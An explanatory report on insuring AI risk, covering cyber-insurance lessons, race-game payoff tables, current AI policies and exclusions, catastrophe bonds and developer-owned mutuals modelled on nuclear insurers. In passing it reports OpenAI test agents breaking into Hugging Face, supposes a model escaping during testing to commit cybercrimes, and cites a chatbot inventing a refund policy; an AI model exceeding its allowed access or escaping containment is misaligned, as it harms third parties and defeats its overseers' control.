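Cyber insurance covers losses from hacking and similar incidents, and is probably the closest precedent for insuring AI. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that cyber insurance has done little to make companies more secure, and that insurers would face the same problems with AI, often more severely.

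Cyber insurers started with very little data. American companies had to report breaches of personal data, but could usually keep other attacks secret, and most did. Early policies therefore covered little besides data breaches. Even after insurers had built up their own records, these predicted later claims poorly because attackers kept changing their methods. Claims for ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, surged in 2019 and 2020. Insurers had not expected this, and doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

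Insurers have also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. They usually rely on a long questionnaire, which often misses how well a company has set up its defences. For example, two companies might both say they use multi-factor authentication, even though one has exempted its administrators, whose accounts a hacker would most like to steal. Insurers mostly base premiums on a company's revenue and industry instead, so a company that spends more on security often pays no less. A more thorough inspection would help, but customers find it intrusive and may go to an insurer that asks fewer questions.

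Insurers also lack good evidence about which defences work best, partly because the lawyers they provide after an attack may not want investigators to record what went wrong, in case it helps someone sue. Trout adds that these lawyers have sometimes stopped investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that was attacked. These practices may save the insurer money on a claim, but they make later attacks harder to prevent.

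One cyber incident can hit many customers at once, because so many companies rely on Windows or Amazon's cloud. Cyber insurers can't spread this risk as fire insurers do by covering many towns, so they limit how much cover they sell.

Schwarcz and Wolff see much the same problems in AI. Companies can keep many incidents to themselves, and the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that AI wrote the malicious code. Few insurers employ people who could audit a frontier model, and experts disagree about which safeguards work. A fault in one popular model could also affect thousands of businesses. Self-driving cars are easier to insure because their crashes are visible and frequent enough to count. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to help developers avoid liability without making their systems much safer, and would rather start with laws that require companies to report incidents. California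 claims that OpenAI did not tell the public about most of its incidents with agents, which suggests they are right to worry about a lack of data. An insurer could insist on knowing about such incidents before selling a policy, but it would have to be willing to lose the customer.

Trout judges the same history more favorably. In 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, cyber insurers' losses came to only 32.4% of their premiums. Trout attributes their heavy losses in 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected computers. The pandemic can't be the whole explanation if ransomware claims were already surging in 2019. More importantly, an insurer that charges enough can make a profit even if its customers suffer as many attacks as ever. Trout accepts that the industry's overall results are weak evidence of whether it can price individual customers'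 risks, and that exclusions helped keep its losses down.

Better evidence comes from how insurers have changed their methods. According to Trout, insurers now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on an annual questionnaire, and agree on certain defences that customers should have, including multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. This suggests that insurers can learn to regulate a fast-changing technology, although they took decades to do so.

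Trout replies that even crude prices can be useful. Suppose an insurer knows nothing about a developer's safety work and charges it $1 million for every ten million users. The developer would pay the same if it made its model half as dangerous, so the charge gives it no extra reason to be careful. But doubling its users would double its premium, which gives it a reason to expand more slowly. Trout thinks this would help because competition makes developers release AI too quickly and too widely.

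An insurer might make AI developers safer if it based premiums on a good measure of risk. Revenue and user numbers don't reflect the danger from models used only inside the company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of an internal OpenAI test, and the company could have run ten times as many without gaining a user. A premium based on how much computing power a developer devotes to risky experiments would be more useful, but the insurer would need to know about the experiments.

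### Which risks and insurers are most promising

Trout's 2025 article tries to explain why insurers make some industries safer and not others. It asks first how badly companies would behave without insurance, which determines how much room there is for improvement, and then whether insurers are likely to achieve it. Trout sorts accidents by whom they hurt and by how large and rare they are. These are the article's AI examples:

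| | Harm to customers | Third-party harm |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A chatbot gives someone bad advice | A model reproduces someone else's copyrighted work |
| Rare and above $100 million | A coding agent introduces a bug that shuts down a client's main system | A model escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes |

Safety has the most room to improve where pressure from customers is weakest. Companies learn from small accidents, but they can neglect the risk of a rare disaster for years without any sign of their mistake. Trout adds that the developer most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. Insurers are more cautious by habit, and the law requires them to hold capital against large losses.

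Whether insurers would make their customers safer depends partly on how large those customers are. An insurer can't justify sending an engineer to every household, but it may be able to for a large company. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. Frontier developers are promising customers in this respect because they are few and large.

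The nature of AI risk makes it much harder for insurers to improve safety. Insurers are best at making their customers safer when the law is stable, the technology changes slowly, and harm appears soon after the mistake that caused it. Workers who breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s often sued decades later, when it was too late for insurers to charge their employers more for being careless. With AI, the law is unsettled and the technology changes every few months. Criminals may also misuse a model in ways that neither the developer nor the insurer expected.

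When a risk is new, insurers like to sell small policies and use the resulting claims to work out what to charge. They can't do this with catastrophes, so they tend to leave the market unless somebody makes them stay. Trout argues that insurers who do stay can judge such risks surprisingly well. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers' premiums implied a serious accident about once in every 400 years of running a reactor, while a government-commissioned report estimated one in every 20,000. The accident record later showed that the insurers were closer. But insurers did not foresee the September 11 attacks or what long lockdowns would cost them, so they seem to be better at pricing risks they have identified than at identifying new ones.

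The type of insurer also matters. Even the sceptics accept that specialist insurers can reduce losses, and Trout finds that most of the best examples of this involve mutuals, which are owned by the firms they insure. Captives, which are owned by the single firm they insure, are the least useful because they have little independence from the company they would have to restrain.

Competition gives insurers a reason to look for savings, but it also lets rivals copy their safety research and tempts them to ask customers fewer questions. A single insurer for the whole industry would keep more of the benefit of its research, but under a negligence rule it might prefer not to do any. If one developer adopted a better safeguard, courts might expect it of the whole industry, and the insurer's other customers could then look negligent. Strict liability would remove this problem, which is one reason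 Trout favours it.

Trout concludes that a law requiring many AI companies to buy general policies of around $100 million would achieve very little. Insurers would exclude catastrophes if they could, and would put little effort into the rest. Trout would instead require a few leading developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes, and would not let them use captive insurers. This follows reasonably from the framework, but Trout does not estimate how much any of the conditions matters. The framework also recommends insurance most strongly for rare disasters, which provide the fewest past cases to test it on.

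### What insurance does to a race

In the two-firm game, the effect of insurance depends heavily on what the insurer does. The winner earns 100 and is liable for all the harm it causes, averaging 8 if it was careful and 48 if it was fast. The table shows each firm's expected payoff under three insurers if the winner must buy full insurance. The last insurer refuses to cover firms that fall below a minimum standard.

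| What the insurer does | Both careful | Only one fast: the fast firm | Only one fast: the careful firm | Both fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges 8 to a careful winner and 48 to a fast one | 46 | 39 | 23 | 26 |
| Charges every winner 48 | 26 | 39 | 13 | 26 |
| Sets a minimum standard and charges a fair premium | 46 | 45.6 | 36.8 | 38 |

The first insurer charges each firm a fair premium, equal to the harm the firm is expected to cause. The results are the same as under full liability without insurance, so a firm that could already pay for its accidents has no new reason to slow down. Trout makes the same point about fair premiums in general. Insurance helps if the firms are judgment-proof, meaning they can't pay for all the harm they might cause. Without insurance, both firms raced when the winner could pay at most 200. With compulsory insurance, a firm with a careful rival expects a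 payoff of 39 from hurrying and 46 from being careful, so mutual care is stable again. But if each firm expects the other to hurry, both still race.

The second insurer can't tell careful firms from fast ones, so it treats them all as fast. Each firm now does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does, because being careful no longer saves it any money. This crude pricing has brought back a race that liability alone might have prevented. It has also made the race less attractive to join, as Trout would expect, because winning is now worth 52 instead of 100. If competing cost each firm 30, two firms could not both expect a profit, and one might stay out.

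The third insurer's minimum standard rules out the most dangerous shortcuts. Suppose this halves a fast winner's chance of causing an accident, from 12% to 6%, so that its fair premium is 24. With fewer shortcuts available, suppose also that a fast firm beats a careful one 60% of the time instead of 75%. The firms may still race, since hurrying is slightly better against a fast rival. If they do, the expected harm is 24 instead of 48, and each firm expects a payoff of 38 instead of 26, with the same even chance of winning. Both firms therefore have good reason to want the standard, as long as it applies to both.

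An insurer is in a good position to set such a standard because it doesn't care which of its customers wins. A developer that skips a month of testing may gain a month on its rivals, while its insurer gains nothing and faces a larger risk. Trout expects insurers to raise the minimum level of safety, but not to push every developer to the ideal level. Requiring developers to hold a minimum amount of money would not have this effect, because nobody would check their work.

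The standard fails if a developer can avoid it. If another insurer will cover a fast firm for 48, the firm can switch to that insurer, much as companies choose cyber insurers with shorter questionnaires. A very rich developer might go without insurance if the law allowed it. The insurer must also see what developers do before release, or they may follow the rules for public models and race on private ones.

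If the insurer can see this, it could also announce which developers had passed its inspections. This would reassure their rivals without revealing anyone's research. The announcement would help even if the premium were fair, because each firm's best choice still depends on what it expects its rival to do.

However, the insurer would choose the standard to protect its own money. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $5 million a year and halves the annual chance of a $100 billion accident, from 0.1% to 0.05%, preventing $50 million of expected harm a year. If the policy limit is $2 billion, the safeguard would save the insurer only $1 million a year, so the insurer would have little reason to insist on it. Trout thinks this matters less once the limit is high enough, because most of what a developer can do to prevent a $100 billion accident would also help prevent a $2 billion one. That is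 plausible for better containment of agents in general, but less so for a safeguard against something like an engineered pandemic, because few smaller accidents are of the same kind.

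## What insurance AI developers can buy today

Trout would require a few leading developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover each. No insurer is known to have sold a developer anything close to that. As of late 2026, many ordinary businesses that use AI have cover for it that their insurers never meant to provide, while the few companies that build frontier models have far less cover than they might one day need.

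### Businesses that use AI

Suppose a restaurant chain's chatbot tells a customer with a nut allergy that a dish is safe, and the customer ends up in hospital. The chain probably has general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures people or damages their property. If the policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer will usually have to pay, as it would if a waiter had made the mistake. Insurers call this silent cover.

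*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in this category as of March 2026. Insurers charge nothing extra for this exposure, and many don't know how much of it they have because they never ask customers how they use AI. It is also growing quickly, since businesses' spending on frontier AI rose by more than 300% in 2025. The paper's many authors include staff of insurers, brokers, OpenAI and Anthropic, though they don't all endorse every claim in it. Several of them would profit from a bigger market for AI insurance.

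Insurers have faced unexpected claims from silent cover before. After the NotPetya cyberattack in 2017, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Its insurers argued that the attack was an act of war, which the policies excluded, but courts in New Jersey sided with Merck.

Insurers can now remove silent cover for AI more easily. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has offered three optional exclusions for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). The broadest removes a general liability policy's cover for injuries, property damage and claims such as libel that arise from generative AI, so the restaurant's insurer would pay nothing. A narrower one removes cover only for libel and similar claims, and the third is for policies that cover a company's products and finished work.

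Some insurers have written their own exclusions. W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for any claim arising from the use or development of AI, to be used in policies that protect company directors or cover professional mistakes. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG and Great American had also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI, although AIG said it had no plans yet to use such an exclusion. An insurer may file an exclusion but include it in few policies. Trout and colleagues want regulators to start collecting figures on AI cover.

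### Policies written for AI

Other policies cover AI explicitly. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, began selling cover for businesses whose AI tools make costly mistakes. The policy pays only if a tool performs worse than was expected when the policy began. For example, a business can claim for losses caused by a chatbot's accuracy falling from 95% to 85%, but not for an expensive error by a chatbot that is still 95% accurate.

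These policies have low limits. Armilla has advertised limits of about $25 million, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, up to $50 million. Terms vary widely between insurers.

Trout and his co-authors recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by a fault in the underlying model, at least until they understand that risk better. A business would then be covered for its own mistakes in setting up an agent, but not for a defect in the frontier model that runs it. Insurers would find this exclusion difficult to enforce without detailed logs, because they would have to show where the failure began.

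Even when an insurer pays for a loss caused by a faulty model, it may struggle to recover the money from the developer. It can usually sue whoever caused the loss, but it has only the rights its customer had. If an insurer covered the full $5 million lost by the start-up's bookkeeping agent, for example, it could recover at most $200,000, because the start-up's contract capped the developer's liability at that amount. So when a business insures itself against AI failures, the developer, which could have made the model safer, bears very little of the cost.

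### What the developers have bought

In October 2025, two people familiar with OpenAI's insurance policy told the Financial Times that the company had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. A third said the figure was much lower. All three agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI might owe in the lawsuits it faced.

OpenAI had also discussed insuring itself through a captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers. If OpenAI put $1 billion into a captive, which then paid a $700 million claim, OpenAI's shareholders would be $700 million poorer, just as if the company had paid the claim directly. Still, money in a captive is harder to spend on chips. A captive can also buy reinsurance, which might bring in an outsider with a reason to ask about safety, whereas without reinsurance OpenAI would be inspecting itself.

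Anthropic's copyright settlement is the best test so far of what a developer's insurance is worth. Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) reports that a federal judge gave final approval in July. Insurance did not cover the whole settlement, and the Financial Times had reported the previous autumn that Anthropic was using some of its own funds. A policy the size of OpenAI's reported one would have covered only a fifth of it. Anthropic was paying in instalments, but its IPO made the last one due within 30 days, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026). A company that can raise $81.3 billion in a share sale has little need for an insurer to pay a $1.5 billion settlement.

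Anthropic is much less confident about insurance for a catastrophe. It warned investors about this in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on October 26 before the share sale. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that the company thinks even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm. Such warnings tend to be gloomy because lawyers write them to protect a company from its shareholders. But insurers say much the same. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, one of Trout's co-authors, told the Financial Times in 2025 that the industry lacked the capacity to cover the companies that build the models.

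### Why insurers hold back

Insurers have few past AI claims to learn from, and the largest concern copyright, so they are little help in estimating how often agents will escape from a test. Past claims may also be a poor guide because agents are improving quickly. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, by the end of a one-year policy, an insurer will be covering agents that can handle tasks eight times as long as when it set the price.

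The worst incidents also seem to be getting worse. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, which the airline later had to honour. By 2025 families were suing AI companies over deaths. Trout and his co-authors think this is because AI systems' capabilities are improving faster than their reliability.

An even bigger problem is that one fault can affect many customers at once, since three providers account for more than 80% of AI deployments. Cyber insurers face a similar problem.

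Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million because of AI. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are unrelated, it will pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500, so it can manage with modest reserves. But suppose 800 of the businesses depend on three models, in roughly equal numbers, and each model has a 1% chance per year of a fault that hits everyone using it. Each business faces the same risk as before, and the insurer still expects to pay $10 million a year. In most years, though, it pays about $2 million, and about once in 34 years it pays about $270 million or more.

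The insurer has to keep that money available, and its investors expect a return on it. If they want an extra 8% a year, reserves of $20 million add $1.6 million to the insurer's annual costs, while reserves of $270 million add $21.6 million. Ignoring other expenses, the premium for each business rises from about $12,000 to about $32,000, even though no business has become riskier. In one survey, more than two thirds of business leaders said they would pay at least 10% more for cover tailored to generative AI. For a company with a $50,000 insurance bill, 10% is only $5,000.

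A business can do little to lower this part of its premium except switch to a less popular model. The developer can reduce the danger by preventing faults, but its customers pay the $32,000.

### A forecast of billions by 2030

Trout and colleagues think businesses could buy cover worth billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers work together. No single insurer would sell such a policy. Large companies buy cover in layers, so one insurer might pay the first $10 million of a loss, another the next $15 million, and so on.

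Insurers could make up for the lack of past claims by testing AI systems directly. An insurer would run an agent through realistic tasks, try to trick it, and set the premium according to how often it failed. It would repeat the tests as the agent changed, instead of waiting years for enough accidents. Insurers would also share data on incidents and near misses, agree on common wording and safety standards, model the worst cases, and investigate claims properly. Many of these tasks depend on each other. For example, insurers need claims to learn which safeguards work, but they don't want to sell the policies that would produce those claims until they know which safeguards work.

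Two precedents are encouraging. In 1894 insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment, which was causing a new kind of fire, and the laboratory's mark of approval later became part of the law. American insurers pooled malpractice claims against anaesthetists, and doctors used them to develop safer methods. Premiums fell and insurers sold more cover. But electrical fires and anaesthetic accidents were common enough to study, whereas a test of an AI agent can only measure the failures that somebody thought to test for. The paper also accepts that insurers will always struggle to price criminals' misuse of AI.

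The 2030 date is more a hope than a prediction. Going from $50 million to $1 billion would be a twentyfold increase in about four years, and cyber insurers took decades to learn some of the same lessons. That hope concerns businesses that use AI. For catastrophes caused by frontier models, private insurers could absorb losses in the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain, according to the paper. Larger losses would need other arrangements, such as an insurer owned by the developers or a government backstop.

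### Pricing a disaster that has never happened

Insurers have sometimes covered other catastrophes for which they had no useful record of past losses. Their record is worst on terrorism. Before September 2001, most American commercial policies covered it without a separate charge. Chicago's O'Hare airport had $750 million of terrorism cover for $125,000 a year, a fair price if terrorists would destroy that much about once in 6,000 years. After the attacks, insurers would sell the airport only $150 million of cover, and charged $6.9 million for it, which implies a total loss about once in 22 years. Each dollar of cover cost 276 times as much as before, although the airport was presumably no less careful.

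Insurers also withdrew from whole markets. They gave airlines a week's notice that they were cancelling most of their cover for damage to third parties from war and terrorism, and planes kept flying only because governments stepped in. Construction projects stalled too. Trout and colleagues fear something similar after a serious AI accident. They think one that did $100 billion of direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion if insurers and investors panicked. (This is a worst case, and other things besides insurance contribute to it.)

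After the SARS outbreak of 2003, insurers added a virus exclusion to the standard wording for American property insurance, so most businesses that closed in 2020 could not claim. A few customers had bought pandemic cover, including the organisers of the Wimbledon tennis tournament, who reportedly paid about $2 million a year for 17 years and received about $141 million when they cancelled the 2020 event. At that price, the insurers would have broken even if a pandemic stopped the tournament about once in 70 years, which seems reasonable, since the last comparable pandemic began in 1918. But when Munich Re and the broker Marsh offered businesses an epidemic policy in 2018, almost nobody wanted it. Low demand was therefore part of the problem, and AI developers who don't expect to pay for a catastrophe may not want cover either.

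Nuclear power is the most hopeful case. In 1957 American insurers had no record of reactor accidents, but they pooled their money and offered $60 million of liability cover per plant. They also set aside much of each premium and returned it about ten years later if accidents had been rare, which let them price cautiously without permanently overcharging anyone. As the previous section explained, their premiums implied a better estimate of the accident rate than the government's.

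But the insurers could afford to be wrong because they risked only $60 million, while a government study at the time put the damage from the worst accident at up to $7 billion. Reactors also change slowly, whereas a developer's models could be unrecognisable long before its ten-year refund was due.

Insurers can evidently price an unprecedented disaster if they limit how much they could lose. But the price may not help a developer judge its own safety. O'Hare's premium depended almost entirely on how frightened insurers were. If AI premiums jumped in the same way after one company's accident, careful developers would pay more along with careless ones.

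### Catastrophe bonds

Developers could also look beyond insurers for money. The world's investors have far more of it, and for decades some have accepted the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes by buying catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes doing the same for AI. For a developer that wanted $100 million of cover, it would work like this:

1. The developer sets up a separate company whose only purpose is to issue the bond.
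2. Investors buy the bond for $100 million, and the new company puts their money into safe investments.
3. The developer pays the investors a fee each year, much like an insurance premium.
4. If no catastrophe happens before the bond ends, the investors get their $100 million back.
5. If a catastrophe that meets the bond's definition happens, some or all of the $100 million goes towards paying for the damage, and the investors lose it.

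The money is set aside from the start, so compensation for victims doesn't depend on whether an insurer or a developer can still pay. Investors can lose their whole investment, but no more.

The AI Frontiers proposal assumes a 2% chance each year that investors lose all the money they put up. Investors want much more than 2% for taking a risk they understand poorly, so the proposal adds four to six times the expected loss, for a total of 10% to 14% a year. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, they could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. The proposal suggests the market might reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

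At these prices, a developer with $100 million of cover would pay $10 million to $14 million a year for an expected payout of $2 million. Anthropic could pay a $100 million bill from its own funds, so it would have little reason to buy the bond unless a law required it, which the proposal also suggests.

The high price could give developers a stronger incentive to reduce risk, because the proposal would tie each developer's fee to an independent index of its safety practices. If a developer halved its risk from 2% to 1%, and its fee fell in proportion from 10% to 5%, it would save $5 million a year, five times the fall in the expected payout. But if the catastrophe would cost $10 billion, the same improvement would spare the public an average of $100 million a year, so the developer would still receive only a twentieth of the benefit. Someone would also have to build an index accurate enough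 to distinguish a 1% risk from a 2% risk.

Defining the catastrophe may be harder still. A bond could pay when a court awards damages, which is accurate but might take years. It could instead pay when something measurable happens, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to more than a set amount of computing power. This would be faster, but the payment might not match the harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face might have met such a definition while doing modest damage, whereas a chatbot that helped someone make a virus would not meet it.

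The World Bank ran into this problem with the pandemic bonds it issued in 2017. An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but the bonds paid nothing for it because too few people had died in a second country. They paid for COVID-19 only after the disease had spread around the world.

A third type of bond would pay once AI losses across the industry passed a set amount. Nobody would have to prove which developer was responsible, but a careless developer's accident would use up cover that its rivals had helped to pay for. AI Frontiers suggests combining the methods, for example by setting the money aside as soon as a specified failure happens and releasing it once a court has confirmed who is liable.

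Investors also have reason to hesitate because an AI catastrophe would probably hit technology shares on the same day as the bond, whereas a hurricane does not usually bring down the stock market. They could protect themselves by betting against those shares. According to the proposal, if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would be a sign that the risk was higher than developers thought. It might equally be a sign that investors didn't understand the definition.

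The bonds could help rival developers judge each other's safety even if they covered little. Developers would have to accept audits and publish information about their risks, and everyone could see what investors charged each of them.

### How much pressure this puts on a race

Today's insurance market puts very little pressure on developers to slow down. If OpenAI really has $300 million of cover and pays 10% a year for it, the rate at the lower end of the catastrophe bond estimate, its premium is $30 million a year. If its insurers doubled the premium because the company was rushing, OpenAI would pay an extra $30 million a year. In the two-firm game, rushing against a careful rival is worth a quarter of the prize when nobody pays for harm, which is $25 billion if the prize is $100 billion. OpenAI could also go without the cover, since no American law requires developers to have it.

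The bonds would barely change this. A developer could save $5 million by halving its risk, but Anthropic took in that much revenue about every 80 minutes in the first half of 2026, based on EconoTimes' figure of $16.3 billion for the period. Anthropic told investors that holding back a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position, and a $5 million saving would do little to offset that harm.

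Insurance for directors may matter more. It pays when shareholders or regulators sue a company's directors, who might otherwise lose their own savings. Many would refuse to serve without it. Sellers reports that Anthropic disclosed rising costs for this cover. A frontier developer could hardly accept a policy with an exclusion like W. R. Berkley's, because almost everything it does involves AI. Its insurers therefore have some power over it. They are likely to use that power mainly to prevent shareholder lawsuits, which often concern what a company told investors. This may not prevent a dangerous experiment, because a developer can be honest with its investors about the experiment and still run it.

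Many people who want a larger AI insurance market are not trying to slow AI down. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policies to make insurance "an accelerator, not a brake". Trout's company estimates that better insurance could add about $200 billion to the American economy over ten years by giving businesses the confidence to use AI. Some of that money would go to developers and make winning the race more valuable, which makes liability less effective in the two-firm game.

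## An insurer owned by the AI developers themselves

Outside insurers lack the money and expertise to cover frontier developers against catastrophes. The biggest developers have plenty of both, so several researchers have suggested that these developers insure each other.

They could do this through a mutual, an insurer whose policyholders own it and share its losses and surpluses. Benjamin Franklin founded America's first fire mutual, the Philadelphia Contributionship, in 1752, when fires spread easily between the city's wooden houses. Homeowners paid into a common fund that covered fire damage to any member's house, so they had reason to care whether each other's chimneys were safe. Trout and colleagues credit the mutual with encouraging people to build in brick and with improving firefighters' equipment.

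A mutual differs from other insurers mainly in who owns it:

| Type of insurer | Who owns it | Who keeps any surplus | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary insurer | Outside investors | The investors | Munich Re |
| Captive | The one firm it insures | That firm | The insurer OpenAI has discussed setting up |
| Mutual | The firms it insures | Those firms | The Philadelphia Contributionship |
| Insurers' pool | Several insurance companies | Those companies | American Nuclear Insurers |

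A joint underwriting association is a pool that insurers form, with regulators' permission, to cover a risk that none of them wants to cover alone.

No single member controls a mutual's board, so Trout expects a mutual to check its members better than a captive would check its owner. An ordinary insurer is even more independent, but it usually knows less about its customers' business.

### Why rivals might check each other's work

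Suppose five developers form a mutual that pays up to $2 billion for an accident caused by any of them. If they share the bill equally, one developer's accident costs each of the other four up to $400 million. Each has a financial reason to ask how the others test their models and contain their agents. Each also has engineers who can understand the answers. Trout says mutuals have a good record of preventing losses partly because members find it hard to fool others in the same business.

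The mutual could also set conditions for all its members at once. A developer that spends an extra month on testing loses ground to its rivals, but not if they have to run the same tests.

Members could also pay for safety research together. Suppose a better way of catching misbehaving agents costs $30 million a year to develop and would save each of the five developers $10 million a year in expected payouts. A developer that paid for it alone would lose $20 million a year, while its rivals copied the results for free. Through the mutual, each would pay $6 million a year and come out $4 million ahead. Trout expects joint funding to help research on controlling untrustworthy agents and on testing models for dangerous capabilities. It would do less for entirely new ways of building AI, which might not make members' existing products any safer.

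Finally, members could catch each other's honest mistakes. Suppose each of the five could build the same dangerous system, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If they decide separately, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them releases it. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. If a majority must first agree that the system is safe, the chance of release falls below 1%. Trout thinks joining the same mutual is the closest developers could realistically get to voting on each other's conduct. Voting helps less if members all make the same mistake because they rely on the same misleading test.

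The two-firm game shows that sharing losses is not enough by itself. The winner earns 100 and causes expected harm of 8 if it was careful or 48 if it was fast. The table compares three mutuals. The first splits the cost of any accident equally between the two firms. The second observes how careful the winner was and charges it 8 or 48. The third charges careful firms 8 and refuses to cover fast ones, and the law forbids releasing a system without cover.

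| What the mutual does | Both careful | Only one fast: the fast firm | Only one fast: the careful firm | Both fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splits every loss equally | 46 | 56 | 6 | 26 |
| Charges the winner 8 or 48 | 46 | 39 | 23 | 26 |
| Refuses fast firms | 46 | 0 | 92 | 0 |

Simply splitting losses between the firms creates moral hazard. Each firm does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, because its rival pays half the cost of its recklessness. But a careful firm also has much more reason to watch its rival, because it loses 40 when the rival starts to hurry, compared with 23 if each firm pays for its own accidents.

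If the insurer charges each winner according to how careful it was, the payoffs are the same as under full liability, so there is the same risk that both firms hurry. Refusing to insure fast firms removes this risk, because a fast firm then can't release its system and earns nothing. Each firm does best by being careful, whatever it expects its rival to do.

The third mutual depends on the law requiring insurance. If insurance were voluntary, a firm with only 100 to lose could leave the mutual and hurry without cover. Its expected payoff would be 66, compared with 46 if it stayed and was careful.

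### What reactor owners did after Three Mile Island

Nuclear power is the best-known case of an industry policing itself with the help of a mutual insurer. On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from a reactor. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the reactor never ran again.

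A similar valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made a similar mistake. They avoided a serious accident because their reactor was running at low power. Nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

The public backlash and stricter regulation that followed hurt every company with a reactor, including the careful ones. Trout, drawing on a history by the political scientist Joseph Rees, writes that the owners realised they were "hostages of each other". Before the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants, grade them and spread good practice. In 1980 they set up a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL).

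A plant owner has to belong to INPO to buy a policy from NEIL, and NEIL considers INPO's inspections when it sets premiums. Federal rules require owners to insure their plants, so a company that INPO expelled could have trouble staying in business.

In practice, INPO relies mostly on embarrassment. Its president used to show every company's grades at a private meeting of the chief executives. An executive who didn't mind a slightly higher premium might still hate to come last in front of peers.

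Embarrassment did not always work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. According to Trout, INPO finally forced out the owner's chief executive and chief operating officer by passing damning information to the commission. Trout also cites research suggesting that owners keep regulating themselves partly because they fear that the government would otherwise regulate them more.

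Sharing losses had not been enough to make plant owners create anything like INPO. Some had formed an earlier mutual in 1973 to insure their plants, and from 1975 the Price-Anderson Act required all owners to contribute after a very large accident. They began inspecting each other seriously only after an accident showed them how much one owner's carelessness could harm the others.

### How much the nuclear record proves

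Trout's article on healthy insurance markets reports that critical safety incidents at American nuclear plants have fallen by more than 90%, while each plant produces more energy. The article gives insurers a good deal of the credit. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to INPO and NEIL, because the regulator also tightened its rules after 1979, owners modified their reactors, and operators gained decades of experience. Every American owner joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with.

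Some evidence suggests that the inspections do measure safety. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers harm to the public, makes its own ratings of each plant, and these tend to agree with the regulator's reports and with INPO's safety index. But inspectors can all miss the same problem. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had, over several years, eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a lining less than a centimetre thick.

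Trout also takes the accident at Three Mile Island, which American Nuclear Insurers already covered, as a sign that mutuals work better than insurers with outside shareholders. One accident is weak evidence, especially since NEIL began at about the same time as INPO and stricter regulation. The two insurers also cover different losses. NEIL pays for damage to its members' own plants and for replacement electricity during long shutdowns, while American Nuclear Insurers pays for harm to everyone else.

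Reactor owners had a lot to lose from an accident even if they never paid anyone outside the company for harm. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost roughly $1 billion, while insurers paid about $71 million for claims by the public. But a developer whose agents attack another company still has its own models and chips afterward. A mutual would give developers a similar motive to prevent accidents only if courts made them pay for harm to outsiders, or if an accident at one company turned the public against them all.

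Trout expects the second to happen after an "AI Three Mile Island". It might, but customers could also switch to a rival. After the July attack on Hugging Face, California sued OpenAI but not its competitors.

Most American reactor owners were also regional monopolies at the time, so they did not compete for customers. One company could show another how to run a reactor better without losing business. OpenAI would give up more by showing Anthropic how to train agents.

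A shared reputation can give companies a reason to hide mistakes as well as to prevent them. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging facts about both companies began to come out. Trout reports that they abruptly settled under pressure from other plant owners who wanted to avoid more bad publicity.

### Shipowners and law firms

Many shipowners and law firms have formed mutual insurers with their competitors. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) describes how British shipowners set up the first of today's protection and indemnity clubs in 1855. A new law had exposed them to claims for injuries and damage to other people's property, and ordinary marine insurers did not want to cover these claims.

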